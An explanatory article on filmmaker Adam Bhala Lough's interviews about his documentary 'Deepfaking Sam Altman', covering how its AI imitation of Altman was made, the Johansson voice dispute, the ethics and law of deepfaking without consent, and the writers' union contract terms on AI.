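# Adam Bhala Lough's interviews on AI, Sam Altman and deepfakes

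## The film and the interviews

Adam Bhala Lough (born 1979) is an American film director and screenwriter. His documentary *Deepfaking Sam Altman* premiered in March 2025 at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, Texas, and opened in US cinemas in January 2026. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Lough wanted to ask him how artificial intelligence would affect people's work and the world Lough's children would grow up in. Altman never replied, so Lough commissioned an AI imitation of him, which he called Sam Bot, and interviewed that instead. Over the following year Lough gave many interviews about the film, which are the main record of his views on AI.

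Lough began in fiction with *Bomb the System* (2002), a drama about graffiti writers. He turned to documentary with *The Carter* (2009), for which he spent about a year on the road with the rapper Lil Wayne, who sued to block the film and lost. Lough later told anlen and Cizek, in Documentary magazine's column *The Synthesis*, that he was "partly to blame" for musicians now demanding full control over the material before they let outsiders film them. *Telemarketers* (2023), an HBO series he directed with his cousin Sam Lipman-Stern, follows two employees who set out to expose the telemarketing business. It earned him an Emmy nomination.

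### From a biography to a deepfake

"It started with the strikes in Hollywood and the fear over AI," Lough told Pearlman (2026) in *An Interview with (the Real) Adam Bhala Lough About His New Film*, for the magazine Flood. He belongs to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US screenwriters, and took part in its 2023 strike, in which he said AI was the biggest grievance. He wanted to know how much AI threatened his job and his industry, then his children's careers, and then humanity in general, given what he called the "crazy talk" about AI destroying humankind. Altman seemed the obvious person to ask. Lough thought interviewers were either not asking him hard questions or letting him dodge them.

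Ten months earlier, in Doc Walks' *Rosy on Rosy with Adam Bhala Lough* (2025), a podcast recorded the day before the premiere, he had described the film mainly as the story of a father of two trying to work out how AI would affect his children. He also traced his interest back to seeing *Terminator 2* as a boy. The two accounts are compatible, but he had a finished film to promote when he gave each of them.

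His accounts of the original plan are harder to reconcile. He told anlen and Cizek that it was "a basic biographical documentary on Sam Altman" about whether Altman was a hero or a villain. On Doc Walks he said he had always meant to include himself and his family, because other directors were already making films full of experts (he mentioned a large series by Alex Gibney) and he wanted something "deeply personal and deeply human". He may have been describing the plan at different times. But the plain biography seems more likely to have been the original plan, because it is the less flattering story for a director to tell and the credits also suggest it. SXSW's page for the film, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, describes it as a partnership between Lough, Vox Media Studios and the comedian Kevin Hart's company, Hartbeat, drawing on reporting from New York Magazine.

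The project depended on Altman. Lough had told his financiers that he could get the interview, and he said on Doc Walks that they put up the money for this reason and that his contract required the interview. He did not think he was bluffing much, if at all. He had Altman's personal phone number and what he called "pretty direct connections". He called, texted and emailed for months but got no answer. He then went to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco with a crew and was escorted out, which the film shows.

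In *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, Liedtke (2026) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the Associated Press asked why Altman had ignored the requests. The headline's "turned down" is a little strong, since nothing in the article suggests that Altman ever sent a refusal.

In May 2024 OpenAI released a voice for ChatGPT that sounded very like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined Altman's request to provide one. Lough told Doc Walks that he proposed the film's central idea that same day, while walking through San Francisco with his producer Christian Vazquez, saying "we should do the same thing to him." He gave Fortune a slightly different account, telling Nolan (2026), in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI*, that he had "been thinking about deepfaking him for a while" and that the Johansson affair "gave me license to do it".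 Earlier in the Doc Walks conversation, he had said he made the decision when he was removed from OpenAI. Probably he already had the idea, and the dispute made it feel permissible.

Lough also thought that interviewing an AI version of Altman might satisfy his contract, reasoning, "That should count right?" He says his backers questioned for a time why he was spending their money in India, but eventually accepted the idea and loved the result.

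Lough went to India because, he says, no US company would do the work: "they're all scared of Sam Altman." Nolan reports this only as a presumption. Lough doesn't name any company that turned him down, and ordinary caution about imitating a living person without his consent would have led to the same refusals.

The man who agreed was Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whom Lough calls Devi and found through his viral videos. Jadoun comes from Ajmer, in Rajasthan, and works online as "The Indian Deepfaker". Homegrown's *In 'Deepfaking Sam Altman', Devi Singh Jadoun Builds An Uncanny Valley* says he was briefly famous for turning Bollywood stars into Barbies. WIRED's report on the 2024 Indian elections, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, calls him the "poster boy" of an industry selling personalised AI messages to politicians, and cites a large Indian messaging operator's count of more than 50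 million calls using cloned voices in the two months before voting began. Open's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes* reports that a political client who expected a real sex video of himself to leak asked Jadoun for a deepfake one. Jadoun invited Lough to Pushkar, a town near Ajmer, and the crew flew out.

SXSW scheduled the first screening for 8 March 2025, less than ten months after the Johansson dispute. In that time Lough had to search for a company, make the trip, film the interview and spend a long stretch at home in the US with Sam Bot. On Doc Walks he called the film a "year long process", but the list of topics for The Chuck ToddCast's *Interview Only w/ Adam Bhala Lough* gives 18 months. Eighteen months before the premiere was September 2023, the last month of the writers' strike, so the longer figure may include the failed attempt at a biography.

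### Building Sam Bot

A deepfake is AI-made video, image or sound that imitates a real person's face or voice. The word combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning used to make them. In the best-known kind, software replaces one person's likeness with another's, as Kashyap explains in an article on Indian law. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A few seconds of publicly available audio can be enough to make one, according to an Ohio University warning about fraud, and Altman has given many hours of interviews.

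A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeatedly making that prediction and adding the result to the text. Given enough of a person's writing, an LLM can pick up their opinions and turns of phrase, but its output is a plausible continuation, which may not be what the person would have said.

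Lough told Doc Walks that he wanted "basically a brain", a chatbot "loaded in" with everything he could find on Altman, including every interview. He told anlen and Cizek that the material included articles, interviews and many years of Altman's blog posts. A clone of Altman's voice read out the chatbot's replies. Lough brought this talking chatbot back to the US and kept it at home.

Recreating Altman's face was a separate job that required an actor. Face-swapping software usually learns a person's features from many pictures and then draws them over an actor's face, frame by frame, following the actor's movements. Lough auditioned Rainn Wilson, Michael Ian Black and John Cameron Mitchell, but Wilson refused the part when he learned that the film would not show his face. Others declined to audition. Lough does not tell Doc Walks who finally took the part, and SXSW's page lists the principal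 cast as Lough, Vazquez, Jadoun and the technology journalist Kara Swisher, with nobody credited as Altman.

Lough thought of the chatbot and the video as "two very distinct objects". He had hoped for a deepfake that viewers could hardly tell from the real Altman, but got something "closer to a video game character". He found the chatbot, with its voice, "fantastic". He attributed the difference to voice cloning being far ahead of AI video at the time, and expected video to catch up soon, perhaps by the end of 2025. Liedtke also noticed the video-game look, but thought Sam Bot captured Altman's contemplative manner and slow, almost soothing way of talking.

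It is much less clear how the chatbot worked. Lough does not name the language model or the voice software to Doc Walks, to anlen and Cizek or to Pearlman, and neither Nolan nor Liedtke reports them. "Loaded in" could describe at least three procedures. Jadoun might have trained an existing model further on Altman's words, which changes the model itself. He might have connected a model to a store of Altman's texts, so that it could retrieve relevant passages before replying. Or he might have written instructions telling an off-the-shelf chatbot to speak as Altman, with some samples attached. This last method takes by far the least work and leaves most of the original chatbot's habits in place, including its politeness and readiness to please. Lough did tell Pearlman that Jadoun "had put in his code that he should be friendly to me," so some of the warmth that Lough became attached to in Sam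 Bot was there by design.

It is also unclear whether Jadoun built the chatbot alone. Lough tells Pearlman that Jadoun created Sam Bot, but when speaking to anlen and Cizek he mentions "the creator of the LLM", whom he doesn't name, and other researchers who advised him. Lough also doesn't explain whether Sam Bot kept any memory between conversations, which would help in judging his impression that it grew smarter the more time it spent around people.

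Nolan writes that Lough hired an actor to play Altman and used ChatGPT to generate a script, which he found "surprisingly good" and "definitely scary", and that the interview followed. She doesn't make clear whether the script supplied Altman's answers. If it did, the deepfaked Altman on screen in India was speaking lines written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, and the chatbot given Altman's interviews was used only elsewhere in the film.

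These gaps matter because Lough did not intend Sam Bot purely as a joke. He told anlen and Cizek that, based on what its creator and the researchers had told him, he thought he might "get some real answers from the LLM". That was unlikely whichever method Jadoun used, because a model given Altman's public statements can recombine them and guess in the same style, but has no access to anything he has kept to himself. Lough seems to have come to the same view, since Nolan reports that he learned little or nothing about Altman from the exercise.

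Back in the US, Lough let Sam Bot direct part of the film, using video-generating software from Runway. Visa trouble had kept Jadoun from joining him, according to Homegrown. At the end, with his producers worried about the legal risk of keeping Sam Bot, he passed it to Altman through Swisher. He told Liedtke that he does not know what happened to it.

This story calls for some caution. *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, on RogerEbert.com, calls the film a hybrid, with parts that "just seem scripted and acted to some degree". Lough himself calls it a comedy. He told Doc Walks that he had fun whenever he fell on his face, since he knew it would make good cinema, and that even documentary-making needs a little of the nineteenth-century showman P.T. Barnum. He was talking about selling films to investors, but the remark is worth keeping in mind. Other sources document the Johansson dispute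 and Jadoun's career well, but Lough is the only source for the terms of the contract and the frightened American companies.

### The interviews, by date

- 7 March 2025, released 22 May: Doc Walks, a podcast by two fellow documentary-makers. It has the fullest account of the production, along with advice on pitching and a fairly cheerful view of AI as a tool for filmmakers.
- May 2025: anlen and Cizek in Documentary magazine, on the abandoned biography, the making of Sam Bot, consent, parody law and the labelling of AI material. They mention that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* is due within a week or two; it came out on 20 May.
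- December 2025: WIRED, the month before the film reached cinemas.
- 15 January 2026: Pearlman in Flood, on the strike, screenwriters' pay, and whether Sam Bot was manipulating him.
- 16 January 2026, the day the film opened in New York: Nolan in Fortune, on Altman's importance, Lough's attachment to the chatbot, and the studios' use of AI.
- 4 March 2026: Liedtke for the Associated Press, on anxiety about AI and the risk of a lawsuit.

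The interviews vary in how reliably they record what Lough said. Doc Walks offers a near-verbatim transcript, evidently machine-made (Pushkar appears as "push car"), of an interview held before any audience had seen the film. The Documentary and Flood pieces are in question-and-answer form, and the Documentary piece was edited for length and clarity. Nolan and Liedtke wrote news articles with a handful of quotations, so much of what they attribute to Lough is in their own words.

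He also gave several audio interviews around the cinema release. Kaspar (2026) spoke to him for 16 minutes on 20 January about the inspiration for the film, in *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, an episode of the podcast Cinemafile. The Jan Price Show's *Adam Bhala Lough on Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2026) followed on 21 February. TechStuff's *What Happens When You Deepfake the CEO of OpenAI?* (2026), from 6 March, covered OpenAI's secrecy and whether chatbots are the future of friendship. Murray (2026) interviewed him for 14 minutes on 26 March in *Byte Into IT*, a programme on the Australian station Triple R. The Chuck ToddCast interview, on 26 January, was by far the longest of these at nearly an hour. It also went furthest beyond the film, covering AI regulation, scams, weapons and the bunkers of Silicon Valley billionaires.

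## Sam Altman, OpenAI and the ethics of deepfaking him

Lough planned to ask in his biography whether Altman was "a hero or a villain", and he says he had not made up his mind. In May 2025, two months after the premiere, he told anlen and Cizek that his "current vibe" was that Altman was "leaning more towards the villain aspects", mainly because of things that had happened since Lough finished the film.

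In January 2026 Lough told Nolan he had "a premonition that Altman is going to be as big as Steve Jobs", one of the people "who change the world for better or worse". Ten days later, the timeline for his episode of The Chuck ToddCast included a heading calling Altman "a Marvel level super villain" and another, two minutes later, suggesting he might be "a flash in the pan, or the next Steve Jobs". The producers wrote these headings without identifying the speaker, so "super villain" may be Todd's phrase, or a joke. TechStuff's summary of a conversation with Lough describes OpenAI as "secretive, cult-like", which also may not be his wording.

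Lough's claim that he started out undecided is easy to believe about the biography but harder to believe about the film he ended up making. He already thought Altman was dodging hard questions, and his first reaction to the Johansson dispute was to do the same thing to Altman. He could still have wanted to hear Altman's side despite this grievance.

As anlen and Cizek describe a scene in the film, Kara Swisher suggests that some of Lough's questions for Altman were misdirected and implies that other technology leaders are worse. When they put this to Lough, he said she was "definitely extrapolating", because he had not decided whether Altman was good or evil. That answers a charge of bias, but Swisher's objection to making one executive answer for a whole industry would stand even if Lough were neutral. Lough gave Pearlman a better reply, though to a different question, when he said Altman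 was "the place to start" because he is "basically the guy who's ferrying us into the future". On that view Altman's importance justifies the choice, however he compares morally with his rivals. But the ToddCast timeline also has headings to the effect that Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT and that Elon Musk is "even more of a villain than Altman", so by then the conversation had come close to Swisher's position.

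Altman did not answer Lough, but he does not refuse all documentary-makers. Liedtke reviews Lough's film alongside *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Altman gave Roher an interview, while his rivals Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not.

Lough admitted to Nolan that making the film taught him almost nothing about Altman himself. He based his case for calling Altman a "villain" instead on what he had read in the news about OpenAI's change of structure, the money Altman made from it, the eye-scanning orbs and the Johansson voice.

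### The company, the money and the orbs

Lough complained that Altman took something "meant to be a nonprofit" and switched it "overnight" to a for-profit, but OpenAI's change took years. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* recounts that the company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019, which capped what investors could earn. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and ending the nonprofit's control over it. On 5 May 2025, after objections from former employees and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Lough was speaking at about that time, so the switch he described had not yet happened.

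OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company and that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. The foundation got 26%, plus a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's valuation rises far enough.

A stronger version of Lough's complaint is that the old cap on profits is gone and the charity may have sold its position too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI replies that the warrant makes up for this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's interest at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which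 it gave out about $41 million in grants. The gap is striking, though the foundation had held the new stake for only two months. OpenAI is still a private company, and Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman had ruled out a stock market listing that year, saying that safety came first.

Lough also said that Altman had "made himself 7 billion dollars or whatever it is". This appears to be wrong. Transformer reported that Altman was not taking equity in the restructured company, and a year later he was still explaining why he had none, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. He is a billionaire through other investments. Lough may have been half-remembering press reports from September 2024 that OpenAI was considering giving Altman a stake of about 7%, which would have been worth some $10 billion,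 though this is a guess.

The orbs are real and belong to World, an identity project run by Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded. Each orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code showing that the person is human and has not signed up before. The company opened its first US locations at the end of April 2025, shortly before Lough brought up the orbs. By then, regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, had ordered it to stop collecting scans, partly over whether people who received cryptocurrency in return had freely consented. There is a serious case against the orbs, but Lough did not make it and instead treated them as self-evidently sinister. He also did not mention their stated purpose, which is to distinguish people from machines once AI can imitate anyone.

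### The Johansson voice

Lough relies most on the Johansson dispute because he also uses it to justify the film. He says of Johansson and Altman, "She said no, and then he went and stole it anyway". Altman then tweeted the word "her".

In a statement on 20 May 2024, Johansson said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined for personal reasons. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, using a voice called Sky. Altman posted the word "her" that day, the title of Spike Jonze's 2013 film in which Johansson voices an AI that a lonely man falls in love with. Johansson said that Altman had contacted her agent two days before the demonstration to ask her to reconsider, and that OpenAI went ahead before they could speak. She said Sky sounded so much like her that friends and news outlets could not tell the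 two voices apart. Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made the voice, and the company withdrew it.

OpenAI says that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it did not name, to protect her privacy. It says it chose five voices from more than 400 submissions, recorded them in June and July 2023 and released them that September. Altman said the company had cast the actress before anyone approached Johansson and had never meant her to sound like Johansson. He apologised for not communicating better. The Washington Post then reviewed casting documents and recordings, and reported that the call for actors had not mentioned Johansson.

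If those dates are right, Lough has the order of events backwards, because OpenAI had recorded Sky before Johansson refused. There is also no evidence that it built the voice from her recordings. Nolan's phrase "legal fight" slightly overstates the affair, which in 2024 went no further than lawyers' letters. Lough still has some grounds for suspicion, because Altman wanted Johansson, tried again two days before the launch, and then drew attention to the resemblance himself. The most charitable reading is that Altman did not arrange the resemblance but was pleased by it.

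Whether OpenAI intended to imitate Johansson would have mattered in court. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial. She refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California. Johansson would have had a similar argument if OpenAI had sought a soundalike, but a much weaker one if it had hired an actress who happened to sound like her.

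### Going ahead without consent

"Like he did this to her, so I'm going to do it to him," Lough told Nolan. This is an awkward ethical defense, because if using Johansson's voice without permission was wrong, so was using Altman's, and if it wasn't, Lough had nothing to retaliate for. He also cloned Altman's voice for Sam Bot, while OpenAI denies cloning Johansson's. In his defense, satirists have long turned techniques on the people who profit from them, and doing so may show an audience what is objectionable about a technique better than an argument would.

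Lough told Liedtke that the affair had "legally made us feel like we have license to do this". It gave him no such licence, because a wrong done to Johansson does not cancel Altman's rights over his own voice and face. US courts sometimes refuse to help a claimant who has "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to bear on the dispute between the two parties, and Lough had no part in the dispute over Sky. In practice, though, if Altman sued, Lough's lawyers would probably try to question Altman under oath about how OpenAI chose that voice. This may be part of why Lough feels "as close to bulletproof as possible", although lawyers warn him in the film about the legal risks.

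Lough told anlen and Cizek that "a bigger part of it" was that Altman is a public figure who has "given up a certain right to privacy". That is partly true. Journalists may investigate powerful people without their permission, and a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. But fame does not make a person's voice free for anyone to use, and Midler won her case partly because she was famous. Johansson is also at least as much of a public figure as Altman, so anyone who excuses Lough on these grounds would largely have to excuse OpenAI too.

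Lough's defense also relies on his having asked Altman and received no reply. Reporters do publish when a subject ignores them, and they usually note the silence, but that lets them run a story about the person, not supply the person's answers. It is also odd to treat silence as more permissive than the "no" that Lough blames Altman for disregarding. One ToddCast heading reads "Altman uses AI to read and summarize his emails, he doesn't read them". If that is accurate, some of Lough's requests may never have reached Altman, and his silence may not have been deliberate, although Lough also called and texted.

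Lough's remaining arguments are that the film is parody and that it fools no one. He calls parody law his "safety net", but he conceded to anlen and Cizek that the film "wasn't a total parody", because he had hoped Sam Bot would give him some real answers. This weakens his ethical case more than his legal one. A parody's lines don't need to be true, but a filmmaker who thinks an imitation might reveal what a living man really believes risks attributing false beliefs to him. A disclaimer that the face is fake doesn't remove that risk. Lough avoided the problem because the chatbot revealed nothing.

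### Parody and the right of publicity

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. It comes from state law, so it varies across the US, and it is strongest in advertising and merchandise. New York, where the film opened, requires written consent for uses in advertising or trade, but its courts make exceptions for news and art. Films, books and plays have much more protection than advertising and merchandise because the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees free speech, even in works sold for profit.

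The law has no general exemption for parody. In copyright law, parody means borrowing from a work to comment on it, and it can count as fair use. The leading case on parody of a person is *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988). The Supreme Court held that a well-known preacher could not recover damages for emotional distress over a crude mock advertisement about him, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.

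California courts also ask whether an artist has transformed a likeness into something new or just reproduced it. Two cases show how this might apply to Sam Bot. In 2018 a state appeals court threw out the actress Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television drama that portrayed her without permission, holding that its makers did not need to buy her consent. In 2013, however, a federal appeals court let college football players pursue the makers of a video game because it showed realistic digital versions of them doing what they were famous for. The deepfake Lough first wanted, nearly indistinguishable from Altman and giving an interview as Altman does, would have been uncomfortably close to that game. The video he got disappointed him, but it probably left him in a stronger legal position, because its Altman looked artificial and acted strangely, and it was part of a comedy about a man who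 can't get an interview.

None of those cases involved a chatbot, so nobody can be certain how a court would treat one. But the film is a documentary that comments on Altman, identifies the imitation in its title and shows how Jadoun made it. Those facts would protect Lough far better than OpenAI's treatment of Johansson would, even if the film contained no parody. Lough also mentioned a private check on filmmakers, errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims over a film's content. He said a director can generate anything with AI, but that doesn't mean an insurer will cover it or anyone will release it. Homegrown notes the irony of a production worrying about lawsuits for scraping Altman's likeness when critics accuse his company of taking creative work without consent.

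Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems keen to test any of this. In January 2026 Nolan reported that Altman had not commented publicly on the film and that OpenAI had not immediately answered her request for comment. Liedtke got no answer from the company in March either. In October 2025, however, after the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained about deepfakes made with OpenAI's video app Sora, Altman said the company was "deeply committed to protecting performers from the misappropriation of their voice and likeness" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Hollywood Has to Learn to Love AI. You Too, Mr. Beast*, 2025). He also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone control over digital replicas of themselves. The bill has exceptions for documentary and parody, so Lough could probably have made his film under it.

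### Labels, better fakes and regulation

Lough told anlen and Cizek that he was still looking for guidance on disclosure "from the elders in the community". For now, he favoured marking AI-altered material "in some very small way". He saw no need for a mark where the AI is obvious, as he thinks it is in his film, but would want one where the material might feel manipulative.

Lough's exception for "obvious" AI is sensible for someone who watches the whole film in a cinema, but it works less well for a thirty-second clip on a phone, with the title and explanation cut off. Whether AI is obvious also depends on how bad it looks. Lough expected fake video to catch up with cloned voices soon, and as it does, his exception covers fewer cases.

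The prediction came true roughly when he expected. By October 2025 Sora was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and KQED was describing its deepfakes as "incredibly realistic". One viral deepfake showed Altman shoplifting. Altman had let Sora's users make deepfakes of him, so within a year of Lough's trip to India, anyone with the app could make a better-looking one than Lough's. Deepfakes are also now possible in live calls. 404 Media's *The Chinese Deepfake Software Powering Scams* describes Haotian AI, a program that lets a caller appear as someone else on Zoom, Teams or WhatsApp.

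In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promoted the company's AI agent, Muse, with an Instagram video showing an AI-generated Altman on a video call, in face paint and a furry suit. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) calls the likeness realistic and notes that the post did not clearly disclose that it was synthetic. Wang's clip is a joke, like much of Lough's film, but Lough's use of Altman is much easier to defend because Wang's clip also advertises a competitor's product, and the right of publicity is strongest in advertising.

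On regulation, Lough's written interviews rely on existing law and voluntary labels, and he names no bill. He seems to have gone further on the ToddCast. According to the programme's summary, he explained what lawmakers misunderstand about regulating a fast-changing technology, and one timeline heading is a proposal that AI image and video generators "should be forced to include a logo". If the proposal was Lough's, he had moved from asking filmmakers to label their work to requiring technology companies to do it. But people can remove logos. Within days of Sora 2's release, websites were offering to strip its watermark, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 watermark removers flood the web*. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told the site that slight changes to a video's hue and brightness could also defeat the hidden data meant to identify it as AI-made. A compulsory logo would still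 help with people who are careless or in a hurry. It would do little about the scams also covered in the timeline, where the suggested remedy is for families to agree on a safe word.

US law on deepfakes is a patchwork. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, but it does not cover a film like Lough's. Tennessee extended its right of publicity to voices in 2024, with AI clones in mind. Twenty states have laws against deceptive deepfakes of political candidates, according to Stewart and Littau (2026), who think most of these laws face serious First Amendment problems. They told First Amendment Watch, in *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, that compulsory labels are the most effective approach likely to survive in court. Haynes Boone's *As deepfakes proliferate legal protections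 struggle to keep pace* lists sponsors from both parties for the NO FAKES Act, which was still a bill at the start of 2026. Federal judges are also considering new rules for evidence that may be fake. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had warned them that deepfakes could cause trouble, though only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had yet faced a challenge of that kind.

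## AI and the work of writers and filmmakers

Lough's most specific worry about AI concerns how studios pay for scripts. A step deal is a screenwriting contract that pays separately for a first draft, a rewrite and a polish. Lough told Pearlman that, before the strike, studios and networks "were starting to have AI do the first draft" and then hiring a professional for the rewrite and polish. He said this would cut a writer's fee "in half, if not more", and called it a threat "you can quantify in dollars".

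As a hypothetical example, a deal might pay a writer $50,000 for the first draft, $30,000 for the rewrite and $20,000 for the polish. If the studio generated the first draft with AI, it would pay the writer $50,000 instead of $100,000. If the first draft accounted for $60,000 of the total, the writer would get $40,000. The writer would also do less work, but how much less depends on the quality of the generated draft, because a writer who has to throw most of it away is writing a first draft but being paid for a rewrite.

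Studios may not have started doing this when the strike began in May 2023, since ChatGPT had been public for only five months. In *My history with AI*, a post from that month, negotiating committee member August (2023) described the union's aim as protecting writers from "having AI write or rewrite us". That sounds like a precaution, so Lough may be remembering something writers feared as something studios already did.

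### What the union won

Under the writers' strike settlement, nothing a machine writes can count as "literary material", the contract's name for the writing it covers. That clause doesn't stop a studio from generating a script, although Lough said the strike succeeded in keeping studios "from using AI to do a first draft". Many summaries of the settlement give the same impression. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Related Terms of Hollywood Writer's Strike Settlement* (2023), for example, lists a term under which AI "can't write or rewrite literary material".

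The contract removes most of the saving. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer, so the studio can't pay only a rewrite fee. In the example above, the writer would earn $50,000 instead of $30,000 for the first pass. The studio also has to tell the writer that AI produced the material, and it can't require a writer to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the company agrees.

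The rule protects the price of each step, but the studio still decides how many steps to order. If the AI draft left the writer with less work to do, the studio might skip the rewrite and pay $70,000 for a first draft and a polish. AI could therefore still reduce a writer's income without the studio breaching the contract, although by less than Lough feared.

The contract also protects writers' residuals, the payments they receive when a studio reuses their work, though Lough did not mention this. AI-generated text can't count as "source material", the term for an existing work, such as a novel, on which a script is based. Source material affects a writer's credit, which in turn affects residuals. Under the 2023 terms, a television writer credited only with the teleplay because the episode came from source material received about two-thirds of the full fixed residual, according to WGA's *2026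 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Without the AI clause, a studio might have argued that a chatbot's outline was source material and reduced the writer's residuals.

All of Lough's interviews predate the union's next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The WGA (2026) announced that members ratified it in April with 90% in favour. The negotiations were mainly about the union's health fund. On AI, the contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that companies notify the union in writing if they license writers' scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. This is a modest gain, since the WGA's summary mentions no veto or guaranteed payment.

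Two changes may matter more to Lough's example, though the summary lists them under screenwriters' employment rather than AI. The guarantee of a second paid step now covers first-draft writers hired at up to 225% of the minimum fee, up from 200%. That makes it harder for a studio to hire a cheaper writer for only one draft. The contract also sets a higher minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. For a high-budget feature, the minimum is $57,500. A writer hired to fix a hopeless draft of such a film would get at least that if their own contract calls the job a page-one rewrite.

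### Are studios doing it anyway?

Lough doubts that studios obey these rules, but his confidence differed greatly between two interviews published a day apart. In the first, he told Pearlman that the union's victory "doesn't mean they're not still doing it anyway without us knowing." In the second, he told Nolan that studios were using AI to write feature screenplays and "x-ing out the writer", adding, "I know that they're doing it, even though they say they're not". He named no studio, script or witness in either interview, so the accusation is unsupported, though he may have heard something from colleagues that he couldn't repeat.

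Independent reporting supports a weaker claim, that people in the industry use AI for many tasks around a script. iHeart's podcast episode *Everyone in Hollywood Already Uses AI* covers topics including automated script analysis and visual effects. Studios receive far more scripts than their executives can read, so they have an obvious reason to buy software that summarises them, and the disclosure rule covers only material that a company gives to a writer. A summary of an episode of The Rich Roll Podcast also says that the journalist Nick Bilton was in the writers' room of a Netflix show when ChatGPT launched, and that he experimented with AI-assisted writing. The contract now permits writers to do this with the company's consent, and his experiments aren't evidence that studios hide AI-written drafts.

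The union asks members to report any AI they encounter at work, and has appointed a committee to track their experiences with it. Its published account of its AI work describes court filings, letters to studio heads and support for several bills, but mentions no case of a studio being caught passing off an AI script as human work. This is some evidence against Lough's claim, though secret use would be hard to catch.

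Lisa Califf, a lawyer who worked on Lough's film, disagrees with him. In a discussion with Lough reported in Film Independent's *How 'Deepfaking Sam Altman' Takes on the Legality of A.I* (2025), she called the worry about machine-written scripts an "overarching fear". US law gives no copyright to text that a machine writes alone, and she argued that no studio would spend millions on a film if anyone else could make a version of the same script. This is a good reason not to film a chatbot's script unchanged, but a weaker answer to the practice Lough described, in which a human rewrites the draft. The writer's own contributions can be protected, and the studio would normally own them. A studio that hid the origin of the draft would, however, be breaking its agreement with the union and might have to mislead the Copyright Office when registering the script.

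### A tool for filmmakers

Lough is much more relaxed about AI when he talks as a director. The day before the premiere, he told Doc Walks that he came away from making the film thinking AI is "just another tool in the toolkit for us" and won't "take all our jobs." He then quoted his own line from the end of the film, that the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot from *Terminator 2*, isn't coming for his job "anytime soon".

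His best example comes from a scene in *Telemarketers* in which a radio in the background was playing a song by a very big artist. A filmmaker normally needs permission to use both the composition and the recording, and Lough told anlen and Cizek that on earlier films he would probably have had to cut the scene. This time, a friend of his editor had designed an AI tool that removed the song and kept the dialogue. Such tools are usually trained on mixes of separately recorded speech and music until they can estimate which parts of a new recording belong to each.

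When HBO broadcast *Telemarketers* in August 2023, Lough's union was on strike, partly over a different kind of AI from the one he had used on the series. His use of AI did not really conflict with the strike, because the tool saved a scene that a human crew had shot. It probably cost the songwriter nothing, since Lough would otherwise have cut the scene. Califf sees no copyright problem with cleaning up sound or sharpening old footage, as long as the material clearly belongs to the film.

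Inventing footage is harder to defend in a documentary. An unattributed prediction that AI "will be very useful in creating archival footage" appears as a heading in the timeline for The Chuck ToddCast. Viewers treat archive film as a record that something happened, which generated footage can't be. Califf nevertheless thinks a documentary about a dead star such as Frank Sinatra could use AI in place of archive film or re-enactments, if the audience understood what it was seeing.

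### Sam Bot directs

In his other experiment with AI as a filmmaking tool, Lough let Sam Bot direct. He told Pearlman that he expected the chatbot "to do a terrible job", which would show that humans are better at directing. It did worse than he expected, but he was making a comedy and wanted the film to be as funny as possible. Runway's models, which turn written descriptions and still images into short video clips, generated the result. Nolan describes it as "a comical script of AI slop", slop being the usual word for low-quality AI material produced in bulk.

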